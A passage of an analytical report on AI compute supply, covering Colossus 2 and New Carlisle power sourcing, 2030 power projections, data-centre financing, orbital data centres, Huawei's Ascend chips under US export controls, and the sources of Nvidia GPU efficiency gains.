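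SpaceXAI had by then agreed to remove all of them. The last must go by July 2027, according to the Memphis Flyer (2026). Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that the state is letting some run up to five months past their original deadline. The company will replace them with a permanent plant of 41 turbines, for which it has a permit.

That plant will have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, which is less than the IT power capacity Colossus 2 already has, even without counting cooling. Data centres use only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so the plant might barely cover average demand if every turbine ran all the time. SpaceXAI needs another source of power to run the site comfortably and to expand it to the 1.5 gigawatts of IT power that Epoch AI expects in 2027. It has ordered 1.9 gigawatts of larger turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan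 Enerbility, and in 2025 the Memphis utility was studying a grid connection of between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts. If neither is ready in time, SpaceXAI will have to leave some of the chips idle.

### New Carlisle, on the grid

Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses the chips, instead gets its electricity from a utility, Indiana Michigan Power. The next table compares the two sites, using Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). The cost for Colossus 2 is Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power multiplied by the November figure.

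| | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | Amazon Trainium2 |
| Land clearing began | February 2025 | February 2024 |
| First chips running | October 2025 (239 MW) | June 2025 (398 MW) |
| Passed 900 MW of IT power | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| IT power, late 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Computing capacity, late 2026 | 1.475 million H100e | 0.818 million H100e |
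| Estimated cost | $47 billion | $39 billion |

New Carlisle took about 25 months to pass 900 megawatts and Colossus 2 took under 16. Part of the difference comes from construction rather than electricity, since SpaceXAI started with a finished building and Amazon with farmland. But a ten-month delay at this scale can mean a lot of lost revenue. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion per month for capacity at the two Colossus sites, so ten months of that contract would bring in $12.5 billion, while the turbine purchases that SpaceX has disclosed come to about $2.9 billion.

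The price of electricity matters much less than when it becomes available. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of IT power at full load, plus 20% for cooling and losses, uses about $840 million of electricity per year. The site costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion per year if it lasts five years. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total yearly cost by about 10%.

A grid connection doesn't remove the need for new power stations either. Indiana Michigan Power expects new data centres to use twice as much electricity by 2030 as all its present customers combined, according to Government Technology. The utility has asked the state for permission to build and buy generation for Amazon and Google. The plan's opponents put the cost at more than $7 billion in Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan*. Unlike the neighbours of Colossus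 2, who object to fumes and noise, they complain that the plan doesn't make the data centres pay the 80% that the state's politicians promised.

### Seven months and ten months

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the successive records for computing capacity at a single site since August 2024. The record grew 3.3-fold per year, which means that it doubled every seven months. The record for IT power has doubled only every ten months, or 2.3-fold per year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dividing one rate by the other gives the growth in computing capacity per watt:

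3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.43 times per year

This fits Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% per year. The two Colossus sites also roughly fit, with a gain of about a third per year. The first opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which deliver about 0.71 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 delivered 1.18 million per gigawatt in June 2026. So about two thirds of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from bigger sites and a third from better chips.

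The two doubling times are uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data within their likely errors, the estimated growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold per year. At 2.3-fold, capacity would have grown no faster than power, and errors in the data would explain the whole difference between the two growth rates. The chip datasheets make that unlikely, but they aren't enough to determine whether the gain in capacity per watt is 30% or 45%.

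The next two years will probably depend more on the chips. In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record would return to its trend around the end of that year. One reason was Hyperion, a Meta site in Louisiana, with 3.7 million H100e. But Epoch AI's November list puts Hyperion's final IT power at only 1,632 megawatts. If both figures are right, each gigawatt there must provide about 2.3 million H100e, twice as much as at Colossus 2. Rubin might achieve this, since the estimates in the previous section imply about 2.1 million per gigawatt.

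The largest site by power on the same list is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, it would be around 4 gigawatts by then. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, and Colossus 2 went from cleared land to a gigawatt in well under two years, so someone could still build a larger one by then if they started soon.

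The largest sites get more attention than their share of the supply warrants. If sales have kept to their recent trend, Colossus 2 holds only about 3% of the AI computing capacity sold so far.

### How much power by 2030

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that they contain 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the sites missing from the database are about as efficient, AI data centres worldwide have a total power capacity of about 44 gigawatts, with an interval of 26 to 68. Any projection of future supply starts from this estimate, and the top of its interval is more than twice the bottom.

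Projections for 2030 also cover different quantities. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in 2025 how much electricity all data centres would use. Epoch AI and EPRI projected only AI capacity in the United States. The highest estimate here is the one Europe 2031 attributes to the AI Futures Project.

| Projection for 2030 | What it measures | Value |
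|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity used in a year by all data centres, worldwide | 945 terawatt-hours |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | Capacity of AI data centres, United States | More than 50 GW |
| AI Futures Project | Capacity of AI data centres, worldwide | 435 GW |

The IEA's figure of 945 terawatt-hours a year is an average of 108 gigawatts. Data centres running at 60% to 80% of capacity would need 135 to 180 gigawatts of capacity to use that much. The American figure implies about 70 gigawatts worldwide if the United States keeps its 72% share of AI compute. The high estimate of 435 gigawatts is still far above both. Running at 70%, that much capacity would use about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times what the IEA expects for all data centres worldwide, including those not used for AI.

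The IEA's projection looks too low given chip production. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Chips sold in 2026 would add about 37 gigawatts if they all resembled the B300, and the 26 million accelerators forecast for 2027 would add another 57 to 73. AI alone would need 124 to 140 gigawatts by the end of 2027, close to the bottom of the IEA's range for all data centres in 2030. Memory shortages and late power connections will probably prevent that. Even if only half of the 2027 chips were made and connected, though, AI would have about 100 gigawatts three years before the IEA's date, with ordinary data centres on top. Reaching 435 gigawatts from 140 at the end of 2027 would take another 100 a year for three years, and money is more likely to be the limit on that growth.

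### What holds sites up, and ways around it

A developer who wants grid power has to wait while the utility studies the request, finds generation and builds lines and substations. Bringing in turbines can take at least as long, since the wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA. SpaceX has started making its own turbine blades, according to Tom's Hardware. Both routes also need transformers, which have had long delivery times too.

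Besides the Clean Air Act case, residents of Southaven are suing over noise, and a senior member of Congress has demanded information about the turbines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). The October ruling matters beyond Memphis because other developers have copied SpaceXAI's approach. If trailer-mounted turbines need permits before they run, the approach loses some of its speed, but not all of it, since the state permitted the permanent plant in well under a year.

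On-site generation can therefore get the first gigawatt running, but it's a poor way to power a hundred gigawatts. Small turbines burn more fuel than large power stations to produce the same electricity, and buyers face a long wait for large turbines.

It is cheaper for a data centre to be flexible about when it uses power. A utility has to build enough generation for the few hours each year when demand peaks, and some of it stands idle the rest of the time. If a data centre promised to switch off during the 100 hours of highest demand, the utility could supply it without building more generation. The site would lose 100 of 8,760 hours, or 1.1% of its computing time. For a site that costs $7.6 billion per year, that is a loss of about $87 million, while a single month's delay costs over $600 million. This only helps where generation is short, not where a site is waiting for a substation.

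Companies can also use several smaller sites, each with a connection that a utility can provide sooner. Inference is easy to split across sites because users' requests don't depend on each other. Training is harder to split, though Epoch AI's four-limit study found the delay between distant sites tolerable. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, spans three states. It isn't clear that Anthropic has used all of it for a single training run. Epoch AI says joining campuses into one training cluster is still uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale.

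If that changes, the limit on a single site will matter little for training, and only the world total will count.

### Who pays

Epoch AI's cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power consists of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and electrical work. Epoch uses the same rate for every site, so its cost for Colossus 2 is just its power estimate multiplied by that rate. The buildings appear to have been much cheaper, based on SpaceX's own numbers. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that a draft of the filing put construction for the first two groups of chips at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's benchmark, and that SpaceX could recoup its spending in under a month.

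That would be a very high return, but the figure of $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly leaves out the chips. The benchmark four times as high, about $11 million per megawatt, is close to Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt for construction alone. The first two groups had 430 megawatts of server power, so at $2.7 million per megawatt they cost $1.2 billion, which one month of Anthropic's payments does cover. Their servers and networks would have cost nearly $13 billion more at Epoch AI's rate. For the whole site as it stood in June, the lower construction cost reduces the total from $36 billion to perhaps $27 billion. Anthropic's $15 billion per year would repay that in just under two years, not counting what SpaceX spends on gas and staff, but the contract also covers capacity at the older site.

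At $38 billion per gigawatt, the roughly $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2026 pays for 26 gigawatts of IT power. If sales follow the current trend, the 33 million H100e sold this year would need about 30 gigawatts, so the estimates of money, chips and power agree fairly well. To reach the AI Futures Project's 435 gigawatts, the world would have to add about 405 gigawatts from the start of 2026. At Epoch AI's typical rate of $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, that would cost about $12 trillion over five years, or an average of $2.4 trillion per year.

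Until recently the largest buyers could pay from their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow, the money a business brings in after running costs and before investment, in the third quarter. A company that invests more than this has to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

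The gap between spending and cash flow can widen quickly. Suppose the two start out equal, spending keeps growing by 70% per year, and cash flow grows by 20%. The companies then need outside money for 29% of their spending after one year and for half of it after two. They can borrow a great deal, so spending more than their cash flow won't stop construction. But lenders and shareholders now have to believe that the investment will pay off, a question they could ignore while the companies paid in cash.

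Campbell Hutcheson studied Anthropic's expansion for Epoch AI in August 2026 and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute for the leading developers. Under the Colossus contract, for example, Anthropic gets the chips without raising the money to buy them, and pays from revenue and investment as it goes. The risk moves to SpaceX, which owns the chips. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, which would leave SpaceX with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips that lose value every year. Hutcheson's conclusion also concerns only one fast-growing customer in the near term. Whether lenders would support the much larger sum of $2.4 trillion per year depends on how much AI companies earn by then.

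### Data centres in orbit

Musk's plan to put 100 gigawatts of AI chips per year into space would avoid utilities, neighbours and air permits. A satellite in a suitable orbit has sunlight nearly all the time. Solar cells that convert a quarter of that sunlight to electricity yield about 340 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt needs about 3 square kilometres of panels.

Cooling is a problem of area too. Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel radiates from both sides:

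heat lost per square metre = 2 × emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (temperature in kelvin)⁴

A square metre of radiator panel at 330 kelvin (57 °C), with an emissivity of 0.9, emits about 1,200 watts from its two sides. A gigawatt of chips in orbit would need about 0.8 square kilometres of panel, and somewhat more in practice because the panels absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. Building such a radiator is not impossible, and it could be smaller if the chips ran hotter. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at 350 kelvin the area falls by a fifth.

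Launch is the larger difficulty. If the computers, solar panels and radiators together weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt weighs 20,000 tonnes. Launching that would cost $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, almost as much as a whole gigawatt site on the ground. It would cost $4 billion at $200 per kilogram, but that price would take a much cheaper rocket than any now flying. An orbital site saves at most the $12 billion of construction and about $4 billion of electricity over five years. To save money overall, launch would have to cost less than about $800 per kilogram, and the cost of the panels and radiators lowers that limit further.

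The hardware for Musk's 100 gigawatts per year would weigh 2 million tonnes. At 100 tonnes per flight, launching it would take 20,000 flights a year, or 55 a day. That rules out his date of 2028 or 2029, and probably any large contribution by 2030. The chips would also be hard to repair in space, and they would need the same scarce wafers and memory as chips on the ground.

Data centers in orbit make economic sense sooner if companies can't get power on the ground at any price, because $26 billion of hardware per gigawatt would otherwise sit unused. The industry isn't close to that point while companies can still buy turbines or get power by agreeing to switch off for 100 hours a year.

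## Huawei's Ascend chips and China's separate supply

The world's total AI compute combines two supplies that buyers can't freely switch between. Most accelerators depend on TSMC and the three big HBM makers, and US law keeps the best of these accelerators out of China. Chinese companies increasingly rely on Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer. Its Ascend chips depend more and more on Chinese manufacturers, with SMIC making the logic and CXMT the memory. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, measured in rated FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

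### What the United States restricts

US export controls cover finished chips, chip-making machines and, since December 2024, HBM. The machine controls deny China EUV lithography, so SMIC must print fine patterns in several passes with older deep-ultraviolet machines. China can still buy some of those older machines, along with many other tools. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each made more than 30% of its fiscal 2025 sales in China, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

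Chinese companies used to be able to avoid the chip controls by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is the measure used in Dean's forecast, and the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

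The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American and preapproved companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip factories and packaging companies now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the US government recognises the designer. Before this requirement, Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Officials will review data-centre applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

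US and Chinese restrictions together leave Chinese buyers almost no permitted use for Nvidia's H200. US regulators require them to use the chip inside China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia was assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

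### Many weaker chips in one system

Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, counts as about 0.76 H100e, less than a third of an Nvidia B300. Huawei makes up for this by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks with 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. The table compares this system with one Nvidia rack by multiplying the values for a single chip by the number of chips in each.

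| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Computing speed | 290 H100e | 180 H100e |
| Memory | 49 TB | 21 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 580 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| IT power | 580 kW | 165 kW |

The power figure for Huawei assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the average implied by Epoch AI's estimate for the Horinger data centre. On these figures, the Huawei system has 1.6 times the computing speed and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, and draws about 3.5 times the power. Global Neighbours' *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* describes its computing power as "almost double" that of an earlier Blackwell rack, which is a slight overstatement.

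The Huawei system's 1.6-fold speed advantage over the Nvidia rack depends on the number format. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. In 8-bit floating point, the Nvidia rack runs twice as fast as it does in 16-bit, while the Huawei system gains no speed, which puts Nvidia about 20% ahead.

The newer Ascend 950 does support that format, but at only half the H100's speed. Huawei gave it two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C, probably because SMIC can make small dies with fewer failures. Huawei also split the chip into two versions. The 950PR, for prefill, appears to use a cheaper memory than HBM and has 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, while the 950DT, for decode, has 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300, which has twice the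 bandwidth, costs $40,000, so the two would cost the same per unit of bandwidth. The 950DT is therefore more competitive for generating text than you would expect from its FLOP/s.

Huawei plans to ship a system of up to 8,192 Ascend 950s at the end of 2026. In Huawei's smaller CloudMatrix 384, as in an Nvidia rack, all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so in the new system, data travelling between distant chips has to cross shared links that may be congested. The design suits models whose software can keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well it handles other work.

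### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, a figure that matches Colossus 2's size in June. Horinger's capacity is 5.5% of the 1.475 million H100e that Epoch AI counts at Colossus 2 at the end of November.

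Epoch AI used satellite images to measure the cooling units, which limit how much power the computers can draw. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI chips need, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district, and counted only the three buildings that were running by August 2026. It then inferred which chips were installed from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay before installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

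The substation implies 304 megawatts of power and the backup generators 230, similar to the 286 implied by the cooling. The number of chips is less certain, because satellite images don't show what is inside the buildings and the 76% is an average for a whole district. Even if Huawei had filled all four buildings, the campus would hold only about 137,000 H100e, or 9% of Colossus 2.

Chinese officials put the whole district's AI computing capacity at 146,000 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second), according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as a national total published in 2025 does, it equals 148,000 H100e, and Huawei's campus would account for a little over half. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals 74,000 H100e, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus alone.

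Electricity is not the main constraint at Horinger, where data centres pay about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. But each megawatt of IT power there supports about 480 H100e, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2, so Huawei needs about two and a half times as much power for the same rated speed. Epoch AI expects another building to bring the campus to 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

### How much of the world's compute is in China

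About 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares are based on customs records and Chinese production, but customs records are unreliable where people have reason to falsify them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

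In a separate study, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total, so the total would be roughly 2 million, with 1.3 million from other sources. If the amount from other sources is held at 1.3 million, the interval implies that China had between 8% and 15% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then.

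Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese compute also differ. The shares of 72% and 10% give the United States about seven times as much compute as China, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16. The higher ratio is closer to the estimate in Europe 2031, which gives China about 5% of the world's H100e.

A chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even when a Chinese developer rents it to train a model. China's share of chips by location therefore understates the computing power its companies have been able to use. The November rule may narrow that gap. Soon afterwards, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had reportedly delayed new models because it lacked advanced chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

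ABC Color cites an estimate by the technology company Tencent that average GPU use in Chinese computing centres was below 30%.

### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, so Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how many chips each source of memory could supply.

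| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The figures for smuggled memory are partly guesswork, based on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. But the stockpile should run out in 2026, and production will then depend on how fast Chinese HBM output grows. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers per month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by 2028. Epoch AI bases its projections for Huawei on such estimates.

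| Year and source of HBM | Huawei's output (million H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 0.88 | Under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 | 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese | 11 | 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth of Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The rows that count only Chinese HBM are probably too low as forecasts, because they leave out chips like the 950PR. If Huawei sold 750,000 such chips in 2028, each twice as fast as today's, they would add about 0.75 million H100e. Even then, Huawei would make less than 2% of Nvidia's output. The smuggling row is implausibly high, since it would require more than $40 billion of smuggled memory in one year.

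The 2030 row assumes that Chinese factories process 2 million DRAM wafers per month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Even with that much HBM, Huawei would supply an eighth to a fifth of the world's new capacity only if AI spending elsewhere stayed flat after 2026. If new capacity doubled every year from 2027, Huawei's share would be about 3%.

China's official figures cover installed computing capacity, not yearly output. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the research firm IDC that this capacity will grow from 1,037 exaflops in 2025 to 2,782 in 2028. Measured in 16-bit operations, that is an increase from about 1 million H100e to 2.8 million. Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone equals half that increase, so IDC's projection looks low.

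### Yield and memory against the case for catching up

A wafer has defects scattered over it, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. A simple model gives the share of working dies:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, 18% for 665 and 12% for 800. Huawei's move to smaller dies would therefore have doubled its yield but made the chip weaker. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, puts SMIC's yield on its 7-nanometre process at 26% and TSMC's at 90%.

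Logic yield may matter more once China has enough memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing speed. By 2028 its advantage in memory falls to 11-fold, but its advantage in speed per gigabyte rises to 9-fold, so the total gap is still about 100-fold. Huawei could put more logic beside each gigabyte, but it would then need more working dies from SMIC, which probably can't get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process before 2031.

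The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* overstates how far Huawei lags behind Nvidia. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. But a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production is 88 million H100e, nearly four times what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship that year. The article's point about imports holds up better. Three million H200s would give China more than three times Huawei's 2026 output, so a change in import policy could matter more in the next few years than any Chinese factory.

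Some of the evidence that Huawei could catch up comes from Chinese developers. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2, which briefly led the rankings of openly available models, entirely on Ascend chips. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on them and failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, so Huawei's software has probably improved. More use should expose more faults for Huawei to fix, which is much how Nvidia's software improved.

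Z.ai has also finished a one-gigawatt data centre for Chinese chips and switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. But filling a gigawatt with 910Cs would take about 650,000 chips, more than two fifths of Huawei's expected 2026 output, so most of the site is probably empty. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which would provide about 81,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. It will at first use them only for inference, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

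More power stations won't help China much while chips are so scarce. Heffernan estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. Plentiful power does let China run inefficient chips, and Heffernan argues that energy will decide the contest because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025.

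China has a better chance after 2030. Huawei is developing LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. It reports 54% higher density and 41% lower power in its first phone chip of this kind. US controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment, and Chinese companies have long experience with packaging. But large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips, because they run far hotter and each die is more likely to have a defect. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack logic made on a much denser process.

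## Nvidia's GPUs: why they lead and how much further they can improve

Nvidia designed over 60% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, so the world's supply depends heavily on how much better its GPUs can get. The rated speed of its best GPU rose about 5,000-fold between 2012 and 2024. Nvidia can't repeat most of the changes behind that gain, but GPUs could still do far more work per watt.

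### How a GPU works

A GPU contains many copies of the same block, which Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor. Each block has ordinary arithmetic units, a little SRAM, and matrix units called tensor cores. To multiply two large matrices, the software cuts them into tiles and distributes them among the blocks. A tensor core then multiplies a small piece of one tile by a small piece of another with a single instruction. In the first version, from 2017, each piece was four by four, so one instruction did 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second and does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 540,000 per cycle. That is equivalent to about 4,200 of those four-by-four matrix multiplications per cycle.

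Working in tiles saves energy because the chip reads a number once and uses it many times. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that reading a number from a small SRAM takes less than a hundredth of the energy of reading it from off-chip memory.

Large models need several GPUs even for inference. One method splits a table of weights into, say, four bands, one for each GPU. Each GPU does a quarter of the multiplication, and then they combine their results. The GPUs do this in every layer, so slow links would leave their arithmetic units idle much of the time. Nvidia's NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack, and its switches can add up the partial results, which halves the traffic. Dally (2026) says in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that Nvidia packs the rack tightly so that short copper cables can carry the signals.

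### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The table compares one chip from each of the last three generations. Rubin's 4-bit speed comes from Peddie's *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, and its memory bandwidth assumes eight HBM4 stacks at 2.5 terabytes per second each.

| | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Logic dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
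| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 5,000 trillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | No 4-bit mode | 9,000 trillion | 50,000 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB, HBM3 | 192 GB, HBM3e | HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | About 20 TB/s |
| GPUs in a standard NVLink group | 8 | 8 or 72 | 72 |

From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rises 5-fold and memory bandwidth 6-fold. Bandwidth has kept up with 16-bit arithmetic since 2022, after falling far behind in the previous decade. It is still falling behind 4-bit arithmetic, where Rubin's rated speed is more than five times the B200's. That rating is ten times Rubin's 16-bit speed, though it would be only four times if speed doubled each time the number of bits halved. The rating may be higher partly because it counts operations that the chip skips.

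Blackwell's gain over Hopper came mostly from using more silicon. A B200 counts as 2.3 H100e, but its two dies have about 2.1 times the area of the H100's single die, so it provides only about 10% more compute per square millimetre. Rubin, at 5 H100e on roughly the same area as Blackwell, provides about 2.4 times as much compute per square millimetre as the H100. That is an improvement of 24% per year over four years, well below the 35% that Dean's compute forecast assumed. The difference will matter if a shortage of wafers limits production, unless developers can move most of their work to 4-bit formats.

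### Where the gains came from

Dally's 2023 talk compares the K20X, a 2012 GPU that did 3.9 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which does 4,000 trillion. He divides the roughly 1,000-fold gain among four causes. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the account to the B200, rated at 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
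| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The split depends partly on how the gains are counted. The Next Platform attributes only a factor of 4 in the 1,000-fold gain to number formats, and a factor of 100 to architecture. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes each number a quarter as long, which cuts the wiring and memory needed by a factor of 4. But it cuts the work of multiplication by a factor of about 16, because every bit of one number has to be multiplied by every bit of the other. Both accounts attribute a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process, which leaves a factor of about 400 for design.

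Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up four and a half bits. The software also clips the few largest values, which lets it place the 16 available levels where most of the numbers are. Dally says that clipping makes four bits almost as accurate as six. He expects future GPUs to use "quite a bit less than four bits", though he agrees that the next step will be harder than the earlier ones. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

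Making instructions more complex can now add little efficiency. On an older manufacturing process, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its numbers takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single multiplication and addition. The 2017 matrix instruction has the same overhead but does 128 operations, which take another 110 picojoules. Counting the multiplication and addition as two operations, the total energy per operation falls from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold gain, close to the 12.5 in the table. In current GPUs the overhead is about 11% of the total energy, so removing all of it would make a chip only about 12% more efficient.

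The gain from manufacturing can continue, but slowly, since a factor of 3 in twelve years is less than 10% per year. The process names, which Dally calls "a little bit made up", exaggerate the gain. They fell sevenfold over that period, from 28 nanometres to 4, while the spacing of the metal wires shrank less than threefold.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to double their speed if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The developer has to set the smallest weights to zero and retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. Many models don't meet this condition, and figures in H100-equivalents exclude the doubling. Dally spent years on designs that could skip zeros in any position, and found that the overhead of handling the irregular pattern outweighed the savings. Nvidia could require more zeros in each group,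 but the model would lose more of its weights.

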